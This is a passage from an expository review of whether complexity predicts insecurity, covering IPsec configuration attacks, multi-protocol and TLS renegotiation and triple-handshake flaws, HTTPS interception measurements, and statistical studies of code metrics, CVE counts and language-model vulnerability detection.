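The two sides were closer on the key exchange. Kent agreed that it was very complex, and said this was because developers had kept adding to it and were reluctant to throw away older code. Kent also agreed with the criticism of committees, and said one needless option was included because a single vendor's engineer had insisted on it.

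Radia Perlman and Charlie Kaufman examined the key exchange more closely in *Key Exchange in IPSec* (2000). The first phase of IKE had eight variants, because it came in a six-message and a three-message form, each with four ways for the parties to prove their identities. Perlman and Kaufman proposed cutting these down, arguing from the merits of particular variants. In the six-message form with a shared secret key, for example, the responder needs the right key to decrypt the message that identifies the initiator, so in practice it has to choose the key by the initiator's Internet address. This fails for a travelling employee whose address keeps changing.

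The standards group largely accepted this criticism. IKEv2, which Kaufman edited and the group published in 2005, replaced the eight variants with a single exchange of four messages. The group was more cautious with the protocols that protect the data. It made AH optional and stopped requiring products to support encryption without authentication, but it still allowed both.

### Encryption without authentication

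The danger of encrypting without authenticating was already known in 1999. In 1996, Bellovin's *Problem Areas for the IP Security Protocols* had described failures of both confidentiality and authentication in early versions of IPsec. In response, the standards included warnings but left the choice to users. In 2006, Paterson and Yau's *Cryptography in Theory and Practice* presented evidence that users still often chose encryption alone, as Ferguson and Schneier had predicted administrators would. One Cisco manual recommended it to customers who wanted only confidentiality, because it was faster.

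Paterson and Yau also broke this configuration on Linux, but their attacks depended on Linux having omitted a check that the standards require, so the flaw could be attributed to the implementation. *Attacking the IPsec Standards in Encryption-only Configurations* (Degabriele and Paterson, 2007) describes attacks on such configurations that work against any implementation that follows the standards, which makes the weakness a design flaw. Without authentication, a receiver can't reliably tell that someone has altered an encrypted packet, and the receiver's reaction to an altered packet can reveal the packet's contents.

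The standards had recommended that receivers check the padding, the filler that a sender adds before encrypting, to counter Bellovin's attacks. Degabriele and Paterson found that this check stopped some of the old attacks but made their new ones possible. Their main attack failed at first against OpenSolaris, an open-source operating system, because of a bug in its padding check that also caused it to drop legitimate packets. When the developers fixed the bug, the attack worked. The corrected version had fewer bugs but was easier to break, so counting coding errors would have been a misleading way to compare the security of the two versions.

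The 2007 result also undermines Kent's case for this option. Kent had argued that authentication in IPsec is redundant when a higher layer provides it, and the 2005 standard gave similar advice. Degabriele and Paterson called the advice incorrect because their attacks work regardless of what protection a higher layer applies. Omitting authentication saved 12 bytes, but it was unsafe even where Kent had recommended it. They thought the standards group should have banned the configuration, and believed it hadn't because it wanted to stay compatible with older products.

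### Authenticating before encrypting

Administrators could also combine IPsec's protocols so that the sender computed the MAC first and then encrypted the result, an order known as MAC-then-encrypt. There was good reason to trust this order, since SSL, which protected web traffic, also used it, and Hugo Krawczyk had proved it secure with the most common method of encryption.

Degabriele and Paterson (2010), in *On the (In)Security of IPsec in MAC-then-Encrypt Configurations*, broke every MAC-then-encrypt configuration of IPsec. Their attacks worked against all four ways of applying AH and then ESP (each can use either mode), and also when a sender applied ESP twice, first to authenticate and then to encrypt. They worked because the receiver has to decrypt a packet before it can check the MAC. In between, other networking software, such as the software that reassembles packets split up in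 transit, may react to the decrypted contents. Krawczyk's proof treated the receiver's work as a single step, so it did not account for these reactions.

The practical risk varied between products. McDonald, a developer of IPsec for the Solaris operating system, pointed out in *MAC-then-encrypt* that Solaris's policy settings did not offer the option of authenticating before encrypting. An administrator could still produce this order by sending authenticated packets through a tunnel that only encrypted, but would see a warning about the tunnel.

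Degabriele and Paterson concluded that encrypt-then-MAC was the only order of encryption and authentication that provided confidentiality in IPsec, and that most of the flexibility in the standard led to insecure configurations.

### Whether the critics had named the right configurations

Ferguson and Schneier were right about encryption without authentication but wrong about the order of operations, at least for IPsec. They objected to encrypting first and authenticating second because they thought a protocol should authenticate what the sender meant, and a later book of theirs recommended MAC-then-encrypt. They did say that IPsec's existing order was not always a direct security problem. By 2010, it was the only order that still kept traffic confidential. Kent had defended it because it saved work for receivers, so neither side had identified confidentiality as the reason to prefer it.

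The deletions they proposed would still have prevented every one of these failures. All the broken configurations contain a layer of ESP that encrypts without authenticating, including those in which another layer supplies the MAC. The recommendation that ESP should always authenticate would have ruled them all out, even if the committee had kept transport mode, AH and every other option.

IPsec's record therefore looks more like one bad setting that made many configurations insecure than like many separate flaws between pairs of options. Bellovin had published the case against that setting, based on how encryption fails, before anyone counted IPsec's options. The committee could not have learned from a count alone which option to remove or which order of operations to prefer.

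The counting argument was more accurate about the state of review. In 2010, twelve years after the standards that Ferguson and Schneier evaluated, Degabriele and Paterson reported that no systematic security analysis of IPsec's configurations existed, and that the standards gave administrators very little guidance in choosing between them. On this evidence, the prediction that no IPsec system would be highly secure was too pessimistic, because an administrator who chose encrypt-then-MAC avoided all of these attacks. But the administrator had to know to choose it, and the published advice was contradictory.

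## 2006 to 2017: flaws that appear when protocols are combined

Two protocols can each be secure alone and insecure together. Consider again the key fob that opens a car by decrypting a random number and sending it back. Suppose the manufacturer adds a battery test, in which a garage sends the fob a number encrypted with the same key, and the fob shows that it works by decrypting the number and returning it. Neither procedure has a fault of its own. But a thief can now present the car's challenge to the fob as a battery test. The fob will answer without anyone pressing its button, and the thief can pass the answer on to the car. (The battery test is an invented example.)

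The fob accepts a message that the car made for another purpose, because nothing in the message shows what it is for. An analyst who checks either protocol alone will not find this flaw, because the model of that protocol normally leaves out anything else that uses the same keys.

### From invented partners to published protocols

John Kelsey presented the general form of the problem at a workshop in 1997, in a paper published as Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998), *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*. In a chosen protocol attack, the attacker designs a new protocol that uses the same keys as the target. The new protocol may be very strong by itself and still undermine the target. In principle, someone can construct such a protocol for any target, as long as the two share some secret. Any claim that a protocol is secure therefore needs a condition on what else uses its keys.

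An attacker would still have to persuade people to adopt the new protocol with their existing keys, and it was unclear how often ordinary protocols interfere by accident. Keromytis (1997) quotes an email in which Kelsey admitted having a hard time finding an example, although other workshop participants had supplied several. Keromytis replied that the idea sounded like attacks that mix messages from different runs of one protocol, as Lowe's does.

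In *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks*, Cremers (2006) looked for accidental cases among 30 protocols from the literature. Cremers assumed that the protocols shared keys and a network, and used an automatic tool, Scyther, to search for new attacks. Of the 30 protocols, 23 were vulnerable to attacks that used messages from another protocol.

The number of attacks depends heavily on whether participants can mistake one type of data for another, as in the extra attacks that Meadows found. Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade rechecked the results with Tamarin in *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*. They report more than 100 vulnerable combinations if such mistakes are possible, too many for them to model. With these mistakes ruled out, they list ten vulnerable pairs, on which Tamarin and Scyther agreed. In each pair, the first protocol loses at least one guarantee that it provides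 when run alone.

These figures give a rough estimate of the probability that Ferguson and Schneier's counting argument left open. Thirty protocols form 435 pairs, so ten vulnerable pairs are about 2%. If the 100 or more combinations are also pairs, they are at least 23%. Careful message formatting could therefore remove most of the danger without reducing complexity. Both percentages assume that the protocols share keys, which many real protocols do not.

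One of the ten pairs consists of the Needham-Schroeder protocol with Lowe's repair and SPLICE/AS, another published authentication protocol. When the two run alongside each other, the attacker can learn B's nonce, although authentication still holds. That would matter if the parties later used the nonces as proof of origin, as Burrows and colleagues had suggested. Lowe's theorem remains correct, but it covers only networks where everyone uses the repaired protocol's keys for that protocol alone.

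Blot and colleagues also used Tamarin to repeat an earlier manual search, which had found six attacks among 13 protocols. They found attacks that the manual search had missed. They also found that one of the 13 protocols failed every property by itself, so there was little point in testing whether another protocol could break it.

Checking a combination can take much longer than checking its parts. Tamarin took four seconds to prove that B's session key stayed secret in one protocol, but almost an hour and a half to find the attack that a second protocol made possible. Other combinations took no longer than single protocols, because Tamarin stops at the first attack it finds.

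### TLS renegotiation, 2009

Parts of a single protocol can also interfere with each other. TLS, the successor to SSL, secures web pages. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser and the server agree on algorithms and keys. The server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed document that links its name to its public key. Each side then sends a "Finished" message containing a short value computed from the whole handshake, which lets the other side detect whether anyone altered a message on the way. Either side may later renegotiate by running a new handshake inside the existing connection. A server might do this to ask the user for a certificate as well.

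Marsh Ray discovered a flaw in TLS renegotiation that became public in November 2009. Bortzmeyer (2010) stressed that, unlike most security holes, it was a design flaw. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010), the standard that repaired the flaw, describes the attack. An attacker who can intercept a user's traffic first opens a separate connection to the server and sends some data, such as the start of a request. The attacker then passes the user's handshake through that connection. The browser treats it as a first handshake, but the server treats it as a renegotiation and attributes the attacker's data to the user. The attacker cannot read the traffic that follows, but may get the server to carry out a request with the user's authority.

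Both handshakes worked as intended, and the encryption held. However, TLS did not require the second handshake to be with the same party as the first, and no cryptographic value linked the two. The software above TLS made this worse, because web servers often handled all the data on a connection as one stream, whether it arrived before or after the user authenticated. Some email protocols require a reset when a user logs in, but no rule required one when TLS renegotiated.

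The repair ties each renegotiation to the previous handshake. The client must send a field containing the value from its last Finished message, usually 12 bytes, and the server replies with the values from both sides. In a first handshake, the client's field is empty. If someone tries the attack, the server receives an empty field where it expects the attacker's value, so it ends the connection.

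The change was small but hard to deploy. Some old servers wrongly broke off the handshake when a client sent an extension they did not recognise. Rescorla and colleagues therefore added a second way to signal support, listed as if it were an encryption method, because servers reliably ignored unknown methods. Clients also could not distinguish an attack from a normal connection to a server that lacked the repair. They had to either refuse such servers, many of which were harmless, or accept some risk.

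### The triple handshake, 2014

Four years later, *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, by Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, showed how to get around this repair using resumption, another feature of TLS. Resumption lets a browser and a server that have already completed a full handshake reconnect with a shorter one, reusing the same master secret, the value from which TLS derives its encryption keys.

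The attack starts when a user who logs in with a certificate connects to a malicious site. The site opens its own connection to an honest server and arranges for both connections to have the same master secret. When the browser resumes its session, the site relays the short handshake to the server unchanged. According to a draft standard from the IETF, the Internet's standards body, this works because the short handshake relies only on the master secret and does not identify the client or server. Both connections therefore end up with the same Finished values, which the 2010 repair relied on to tell connections apart. The third handshake, a renegotiation with the user's certificate, passes the check, and the malicious site has impersonated the user to the honest server.

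Nineteen years after Lowe's attack, this one had much the same shape, including the missing name.

Again, most of the parts were sound. Bhargavan and colleagues did not challenge the core cryptography of TLS, and most of their attacks work even if everyone uses only strong algorithms. They said that giving two connections the same master secret does not in itself break the secrecy or integrity of either. The attacks worked because many application designers had assumed three things that TLS did not guarantee: that the party at the other end could not change during a connection, that only two parties knew the master secret, and that a Finished value identified one connection.

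The repair makes the master secret depend on a hash, a short fingerprint, of the full handshake, including the server's certificate. Connections to two different servers then have different master secrets. In The Register (2014), Adam Langley, a Google engineer, described the fault by saying that the handshake "hashes in too little information, and always has". Bhargavan and colleagues proposed the repair as one of two extensions, and reported that the two had a negligible effect on speed and code complexity.

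Langley also urged people not to panic, because the attack affected only sites that used client certificates with renegotiation, and some protocols that relied on TLS to identify a connection. Most users had never used a client certificate. Vendors still took the flaw seriously. *Attack of the Week* (2014) describes Apple's patch for it in a major security update that April.

The triple handshake supports the complexity argument better than anything in IPsec's record. The attack on certificate logins needed a full handshake, a resumption and a renegotiation, in that order, so a reviewer checking features two at a time could easily have missed it. Checking three at a time is much more work, since ten features form 45 pairs but 120 sets of three. Removing either resumption or renegotiation would have prevented this attack, and the next version, TLS 1.3, dropped renegotiation.

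### Products that inspect secure web traffic

Both repairs assume that the browser and the website are the two ends of the connection. This assumption is often wrong because many companies install a middlebox, a device that decrypts employees' web traffic to look for malicious content, and some antivirus programs do the same on a single computer. Such a product poses as the website to the browser and opens its own TLS connection to the real site. The browser accepts the connection because the administrator or the program has set the computer to trust certificates that the product issues.

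*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how common interception was and how it affected security. When a browser requests a page, it sends its name and version, and its TLS handshake includes a list of features characteristic of that browser. If the two don't match, other software has probably made the connection. For example, 82% of the intercepted connections offered a feature called Heartbeat, which none of the four main browsers had ever supported.

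They applied this test to 7.75 billion handshakes from Firefox's update servers, a set of shopping sites and the content-delivery company Cloudflare. They compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the user's own browser would have offered. They graded a connection as severely broken if an attacker on the network could intercept and decrypt it.

| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Of these, weaker | Of these, severely broken | Of these, stronger |
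|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, US users | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher shares of weakened connections (97%, 32% and 54%) than its detailed results do. The interception rates were more than ten times earlier estimates, though Durumeric and colleagues warned that automated traffic disguised as browser traffic may have inflated the Cloudflare figure.

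Inspection weakened many connections, but not all. At the shopping sites, about 69% of intercepted connections kept the same grade. Some connections improved because the inspection product had better TLS software than the user's outdated browser. Corporate middleboxes did much worse than average. They weakened 62.3% of the shopping connections that passed through them and left 58.1% severely broken.

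Durumeric and colleagues also tested the products directly. With default settings, 11 of 12 middleboxes weakened connections and five introduced severe vulnerabilities. Of 20 antivirus and similar products for personal computers, 18 weakened connections and ten introduced severe vulnerabilities. The three products that got the top grade offered the website the same encryption methods as the user's browser.

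Many of these were implementation flaws, such as failing to check the website's certificate or shipping with a TLS library that was years out of date. But the arrangement itself also removed a check. Browsers run some checks in their own code, outside TLS, including whether a certificate's issuer has withdrawn it. Behind an inspecting product, the browser can't do this because it never receives the website's certificate, and none of the products tested did it instead. The added layer had replaced an existing check with a weaker one, which is a different problem from two checks failing together.

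The study graded only the handshake, and even a product with the top grade skipped these extra checks, so the study probably understates the loss of security. But it did not measure how much malicious software the products caught, so it shows that inspection often made connections less secure, not whether users were worse off overall.

### When combinations are safe

The easiest way to prevent multi-protocol attacks is to give each protocol its own keys. Creating, certifying and storing the extra keys takes more work, and users of a large system may prefer one certificate for everything.

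Guttman and Thayer Fábrega (2000), in *Protocol Independence through Disjoint Encryption*, proved that protocols can share keys safely under a further condition. They call a protocol independent of others if using the others never affects whether it meets a security goal. Their theorem establishes independence when the protocols' encryption does not overlap, which roughly means that no encrypted message from one can pass for an encrypted message in the other. The protocols may still share public-key certificates and "tickets", which are encrypted passes that a server issues. As Guttman later explained, one protocol can even produce tickets that a second uses, without the second undermining the first.

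Designers can meet this condition by putting a tag that identifies the protocol inside every encrypted message. In the fob example, the car would encrypt the word "open" with its random number, and the garage would encrypt "battery test". Cremers sketched such a scheme. Other researchers had also recommended unique identifiers, and *Safely composing security protocols* gives what it describes as the first proof that they are enough for running several protocols in the same environment.

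The tags add little to each message, since two bytes are enough to distinguish 65,536 protocols. Coordinating their use takes more work, because somebody has to assign the identifiers, every receiver has to check them, and protocols already in use may need a new message format. Tagging only the new protocols is safe only if nobody can mistake an old protocol's messages for tagged ones.

The proofs also depend on how the model represents messages. Guttman and Thayer Fábrega assumed that two messages are equal only if the parties built them in the same way. Exclusive-or, a common way of mixing two strings of bits, breaks this assumption because mixing in the same string twice restores the original. In *Protocol independence through disjoint encryption under Exclusive-OR*, Malladi (2010) had to prove separately that keeping encrypted messages distinguishable still works when protocols use exclusive-or.

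A tag that names only the protocol would not have protected TLS, because all the handshakes belonged to the same protocol. Marking each handshake as "first" or "renegotiation" would have stopped the simple attack of 2009, but not one that moved a renegotiation from one connection to another. When handshakes run in sequence, both ends must agree on everything in the new handshake and the one before it, even if the earlier one involved a dishonest party. This adds only a few bytes to each handshake, but both ends have to store the earlier values, and designers have to recheck that the agreement still holds whenever they add a feature that reuses a key.

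## 2008 to 2026: whether measured complexity predicts vulnerabilities

The histories of IPsec and TLS show how complexity can lead to a flaw, but not how often it does. Since 2008, researchers have looked for a statistical relationship between complexity and vulnerabilities in program code, where a single product has thousands of files to compare. Several set out to test Schneier's slogan that complexity is the enemy of security.

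### A browser's script engine and Windows Vista

Shin and Williams (2008), in *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?*, applied nine complexity measures to Mozilla's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and compared the scores with the engine's record of security problems. The highest correlation was 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Their companion paper, *An empirical model to predict security vulnerabilities using code complexity metrics* (2008), used the same measures to predict which parts of the engine were vulnerable. The predictions raised few false alarms but missed many of the vulnerable parts. Shin and Williams suggested that capturing the kind of complexity that causes security problems may require new measures.

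Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied a much larger program, Windows Vista. It had over 40 million lines of code, but the public database listed only 66 vulnerabilities in it by April 2009. They analyzed its binaries, the compiled files that make up the system, and counted a binary as vulnerable if a later security update changed it. They then calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the binaries on two lists instead of the raw numbers.

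| Measure of a binary | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Number of edits during development | 0.292 |
| Total lines of code | 0.281 |
| Total complexity | 0.276 |
| Engineers who worked on it and then left the company | 0.270 |
| Complexity of its most complex part | 0.207 |

A binary's total complexity is the sum of its parts' scores, so it grows with size, and counting lines of code predicted vulnerabilities slightly better. The score of the most complex part depends less on size, and it was a worse predictor. We would expect these results if complexity were mostly a proxy for size.

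Zimmermann and colleagues classed all of these effects as small. That somewhat understates how well the measures performed, because vulnerable binaries were rare. If three binaries in every hundred were vulnerable, even a perfect measure, which ranked those three at the top, would have a rank correlation of only about 0.30, because it would also rank the other 97 in some order, although their vulnerability counts are all tied at zero. The same problem may affect the 0.30 correlation for the JavaScript engine.

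A better test is whether the measures can find the vulnerable binaries. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a statistical model on two thirds of the binaries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The best groups of measures had a median precision of 0.67, meaning that about two out of three binaries the model flagged were vulnerable. But even with every measure combined, the median recall was only about 0.2, meaning that the model missed about four out of five vulnerable binaries.

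The measures were more useful for deciding where to look first. The binary that the complexity measures ranked as most dangerous was vulnerable in 63% of the trials, far better than chance because so few binaries are vulnerable. Measures of how the company had organised the work, such as how many engineers had worked on a binary, did better still, at 84%.

### How much reading a prediction saves

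A prediction is useful to a security team if it reduces the amount of code they have to read. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), Shin, Meneely and colleagues measured this reduction for the Firefox browser and the Red Hat version of the Linux kernel, each with more than two million lines of code. They used 28 measures of the code's complexity, how often and how much it changed (churn), and who worked on which files (developer activity). For Firefox, they trained each model on earlier releases and used it to predict which files in the next release were vulnerable.

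Vulnerable files scored higher than other files on nearly every complexity measure, and models using only these measures found about four fifths of the vulnerable Firefox files. But the files they flagged were long, so together they contained most of Firefox's code.

| Measures used, for Firefox | Vulnerable files found | Share of all code in flagged files | Reading saved, compared with picking files at random |
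|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity only | 76–86% | 74–85% | 7% at best; 3% extra reading at worst |
| Churn, developer activity, or all three groups | 68–88% | 49–65% | 16–42% |

For the Linux kernel, Shin and colleagues set a target of finding 70% of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging no more than 25% of the others. The complexity models missed this target in all 100 trials, while the churn, developer activity and combined models met it in more than half. No model was precise. Because fewer than 1.4% of the files in either project were vulnerable, even a modest rate of false alarms produced far more false alarms than correct flags, and a team would have had to open more than 20 flagged files for each vulnerable one.

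Other researchers have found stronger relationships. *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security* (Alenezi and Zarour, 2020) cites a study of 52 Firefox releases that found a correlation slightly above 0.5, and another, based on 2,875 security patches, in which vulnerable code tended to have higher complexity scores. It also cites a Microsoft study that found no significant connection. These results are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, who found that vulnerable files were clearly more complex on average, but so many harmless files were also complex that complexity was little help in identifying the vulnerable ones.

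The relationship may also depend on the programming language. *Java vs. PHP*, by Walden, Doyle and colleagues, compared 11 Java web applications with 14 PHP ones, using versions from 2006 and 2008. Maximum complexity scores were significantly correlated with the change in vulnerability density over the two years for the Java applications, but no complexity measure was for the PHP ones. This is thin evidence that the languages really differ, because the study tested several variants of each measure on a small number of projects, and a few such tests will reach significance by chance.

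### Exposure as a rival explanation

Attackers can only use a flaw in code that they can reach. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) describes a way to estimate which code that is from crash reports. The method is based on the idea that outside data can likely reach code involved in crashes that users trigger. On Windows 8, it selected 48.4% of the binaries, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. The selected binaries therefore averaged about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as the others.

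Some of this difference may again be due to size, since a large binary has more opportunities to crash. But exposure also helps explain a result from Vista. When Zimmermann and colleagues used the other components a binary relied on to predict vulnerabilities, the median recall doubled to 0.4. The median precision was 0.6, slightly below the 0.67 that the best groups of measures had reached. The researchers suggested that these connections indicate what a binary does. Programs that connect to the Internet rely on many of the same components and face many of the same attacks, and a count of lines or branches does not capture this.

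### Cryptographic libraries

Browsers and operating systems are only indirect evidence about security protocols. Cryptographic libraries are closer to the subject, and Blessing and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test the slogan on them. Their 2021 study covers 312 CVEs that eight libraries received between 2010 and 2020, almost half of them in OpenSSL. Only 27.2% of the vulnerabilities they classified were cryptographic, and the share was even lower, 11 of 99, among CVEs rated "high" or "critical" on the newer of two severity scales.

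*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), a revised version, reports similar results. Cryptographic design and implementation issues made up 27.5% of the vulnerabilities. Side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as how long a calculation takes, made up a further 19.4%. In libraries written in C and C++, memory errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the vulnerabilities.

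The 2021 study's main claim about complexity is that larger OpenSSL releases introduced more vulnerabilities. Blessing and colleagues compared each of four major releases with the version before it, counting the net lines of code added and the CVEs that researchers later traced to the release. The releases are listed below in order of size, with ranks running from lowest to highest.

| OpenSSL release | Net lines added | Rank | CVEs introduced | Rank | CVEs per 1,000 lines |
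|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 (2010) | 15,510 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1.0.1 (2012) | 18,766 | 2 | 33 | 4 | 1.76 |
| 1.0.2 (2015) | 22,236 | 3 | 25 | 2 | 1.12 |
| 0.9.8 (2005) | 23,174 | 4 | 28 | 3 | 1.2 |

This is the source of the widely repeated figure of about one CVE per thousand lines. Blessing and colleagues call it a lower bound because some flaws are still undiscovered. But subtracting deleted lines raises the figure. If programmers delete 10,000 lines and write 12,000, the release adds a net 2,000 lines, although any of the 12,000 could contain a new flaw. The rate per line written is therefore lower than the rate per net line.

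### Recalculating the correlation

The 2021 study reports a Spearman coefficient, the usual measure of rank correlation, of 0.8 between the size of a release and the number of CVEs it introduced. The table as printed gives a lower value. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of releases and d is the difference between the two ranks of each release. The differences are 0, 2, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. A coefficient of 0.8 would require the two lists to match except for one swap between neighbours, but release 1.0.1 is second from the bottom in size and has the most CVEs.

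Even a coefficient of 0.8 would be weak evidence with only four releases. Four items can appear in 24 orders, four of which give 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. Nine of the orders give 0.4 or more, so chance would produce that three times in eight. The abstract of the 2021 version describes the relationship between complexity and insecurity as "a strong correlation". The 2024 abstract drops the word "strong", which is safer.

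Blessing and colleagues point out that release 1.0.1 introduced Heartbleed. When that bug became public in 2014, many people began examining OpenSSL, which may be why they found so many other flaws from the same release. The other three releases are in perfect order, but three items fall into perfect order by chance one time in six.

Finding more flaws in a larger program doesn't show that complexity makes code worse. If every thousand lines brings one CVE, doubling the code doubles the flaws, but each line is as risky as before. Ferguson and Schneier's counting argument implies that if interactions multiply faster than the code grows, flaws per thousand lines should rise as a program gets bigger. OpenSSL grew with each of these releases, but its rates showed no clear trend. In order of date, they were 1.2, 0.77, 1.76 and 1.12. Average cyclomatic complexity can't explain the differences either,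 because it stayed between 6.7 and 6.9 throughout, and the best and worst releases both scored 6.7.

The study's comparison between programs is more favourable to the complexity theory. Blessing and colleagues published both average cyclomatic complexity and a rate of new CVEs for four systems, including NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library, and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

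| System | Average cyclomatic complexity | CVEs per 1,000 net lines added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6.5 | 1.19 |
| Mozilla NSS | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Ubuntu Linux | 4.3 | 0.40 |
| Wireshark | 2.9 | 0.29 |

The two columns have the same order, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. Because the second column is a rate per line, size alone does not explain the match. This is arguably the best evidence for the slogan in the study, although Blessing and colleagues present the two sets of figures separately and don't calculate a correlation between them.

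The comparison covers only four programs, and they differ in many ways besides complexity. Most of the gap between cryptographic and other software comes from OpenSSL. The rate for NSS is only about 12% higher than the rate for Ubuntu, and it is based on just 16 CVEs.

### What two copies of OpenSSL left out

Heartbleed also led to something close to an experiment, because within months two groups had released trimmed versions of OpenSSL. The OpenBSD project made LibreSSL to replace OpenSSL in existing programs, and removed support for unusual operating systems and some obsolete protocols. Google made BoringSSL for its own products and removed anything that the Chromium browser or Android didn't need, including some old ciphers.

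Blessing and colleagues then looked at 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL at the time of the split but that nobody discovered until after both copies were out, so neither group could have removed them on purpose. For each one, the researchers checked whether the faulty code was still in LibreSSL and BoringSSL on 11 July 2014.

| | LibreSSL | BoringSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenSSL's code removed | 22% | 70% |
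| Later-found flaws removed, out of 59 | 15 (25%) | 24 (41%) |
| Flaws removed if they had been spread evenly | 13 | 41 |
| Flaws per line in kept code, relative to removed code | 0.8 times | 3.4 times |

The top two rows are from the study, and the bottom two are calculated from them. Blessing and colleagues saw a clear, linear correspondence between the code removed and the flaws removed. LibreSSL fits this description well, but BoringSSL doesn't, because it removed about three times as much code as LibreSSL and only 1.6 times as many flaws.

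The 30% of the original code that BoringSSL kept contained the other 35 flaws, or 1.17 for each percent. The 70% it removed contained 24, or 0.34 for each percent, which gives the ratio of 3.4. The study's text instead reports that 180,000 of 269,179 lines were removed, or 67%, which lowers the ratio to about 2.9. By either measure, a line that Google kept was about three times as likely to contain one of these flaws as a line it removed.

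The true ratio may be higher, because BoringSSL's developers also rewrote much of the code they kept. Some of the 24 flaws may have disappeared through rewriting instead of deletion, and those should be counted with the kept code.

The imbalance has at least two plausible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. The kept code may be harder to get right because it does the work that browsers and servers depend on, such as handling messages from strangers. Blessing and colleagues found in 2024 that over a third of the vulnerabilities were in the parts of libraries that implement SSL and TLS. Researchers also have more reason to search widely used code than a cipher that hardly anyone uses, so the discarded code may have contained flaws that nobody found.

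The study does show that deleting unused code is worthwhile. Doing so removed two fifths of these flaws from BoringSSL without removing any feature that Google needed, and nobody had to find the flaws first. However, the study counts only flaws inherited from OpenSSL, not any that the two groups introduced themselves, so it does not show which of the three libraries was safest overall.

The smaller libraries also grew. By the time of the study, LibreSSL was roughly as large as OpenSSL had been when Heartbleed was disclosed.

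### Simple measures against language models

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues ran a much larger test in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), using 224,533 functions from 755 open-source projects. Of these functions, 6,062 contained a known vulnerability. They scored each function on 23 simple measures, including cyclomatic complexity, the number of loops and local variables, and the number of operations that use memory directly. They then trained a classifier on these scores alone and compared it with several language models.

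The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. The Vista model based on connections between components, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4, would have an F1 of 0.48, or 48 on the percentage scale that Weissberg and colleagues used. Flagging functions by coin toss would find half of the vulnerable ones, but almost every warning would be false, so the F1 would be very low.

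| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, the best specialised language model | 20.7 |
| The 23 simple measures | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model | 5.3 |
| Random guessing | 4.4 |

The simple measures performed almost as well as the best model, and a classifier using only one measure reached over 90% of the language models' performance. Weissberg and colleagues also found that changing the value of a measure tended to shift a language model's prediction by a corresponding amount. They concluded that the models relied on surface features of the code, similar to those the simple measures count.

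The language models' scores are now out of date. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and in the test the models judged one function at a time by its appearance. By 2026, AI agents can read a whole program, run it and check whether a suspected flaw is real, which is a different task.

The score for the simple measures has held up better because it describes the code and its flaws. At 20.3, it is well above random guessing, so the measures contain some information about vulnerability, but it is still low. A method with 20% precision and 20% recall would score about the same. It would miss four out of five vulnerable functions, and four out of five of its warnings would be false. Many of the 23 measures also count things that long functions have more of, so part of their success may again be due to length.

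### Who looks for flaws, and who reports them

Reporting habits distort CVE counts. For 2010 to 2020, the public database listed six CVEs for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL, both forks of OpenSSL. But Blessing and colleagues checked the code and found that 44 of the 59 flaws from OpenSSL had affected LibreSSL and 35 had affected BoringSSL.

Walden and colleagues faced a similar problem with web applications. The database had 494 entries for their PHP projects and only six for their Java projects. They judged these figures useless for measuring security and instead ran the same automatic checker on all the code. Counting only the types of vulnerability it could detect in both languages, the checker found 3,318 in the 2008 PHP code and 7,045 in the Java code. The Java projects had fewer for their size, but clearly far more than six. An automatic checker also makes mistakes, but it examines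 every project equally.

Blessing and colleagues compared releases of a single program, OpenSSL, which removes most differences in reporting habits. But the attention a program receives still changes over time, and Heartbleed caused a very large change. AI tools may cause another. If they make neglected code easy to examine, CVE counts could become a fairer measure of the flaws that exist, but counts from before and after the change will be hard to compare.

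### From code to protocol designs

People still cite the 2021 study in arguments about protocol standards. In July 2026, Peter Gutmann quoted its "strong correlation" on a cryptography mailing list and raised the idea of requiring standards groups to remove something whenever they add something. Neuhaus replied in *Complexity vs. security* (2026) that this was a splendid idea, but warned that vulnerabilities are hard to measure and recommended an article on the biases in vulnerability statistics to anyone planning to count CVEs.

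The study is weak support for the rule, because it measured programs and the rule is about designs. The rule may well be good, but none of the studies from 2008 to 2025 described here scored a protocol design. The missing evidence is a comparable statistical study of designs.

Measures of code complexity can't easily fill this gap, because they may rise when a design improves. Lowe's repair to the Needham-Schroeder protocol, for example, would normally add a few lines and another branch to a program. The database also probably wouldn't record the original flaw, since its entries mostly concern particular products.

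The finding that over a third of library vulnerabilities were in SSL and TLS code comes closest to linking design complexity to vulnerabilities. These protocols have many options and states, so programmers may make more mistakes when implementing them. But attackers can also reach this code more easily than the rest of a library, and researchers have more reason to examine it.

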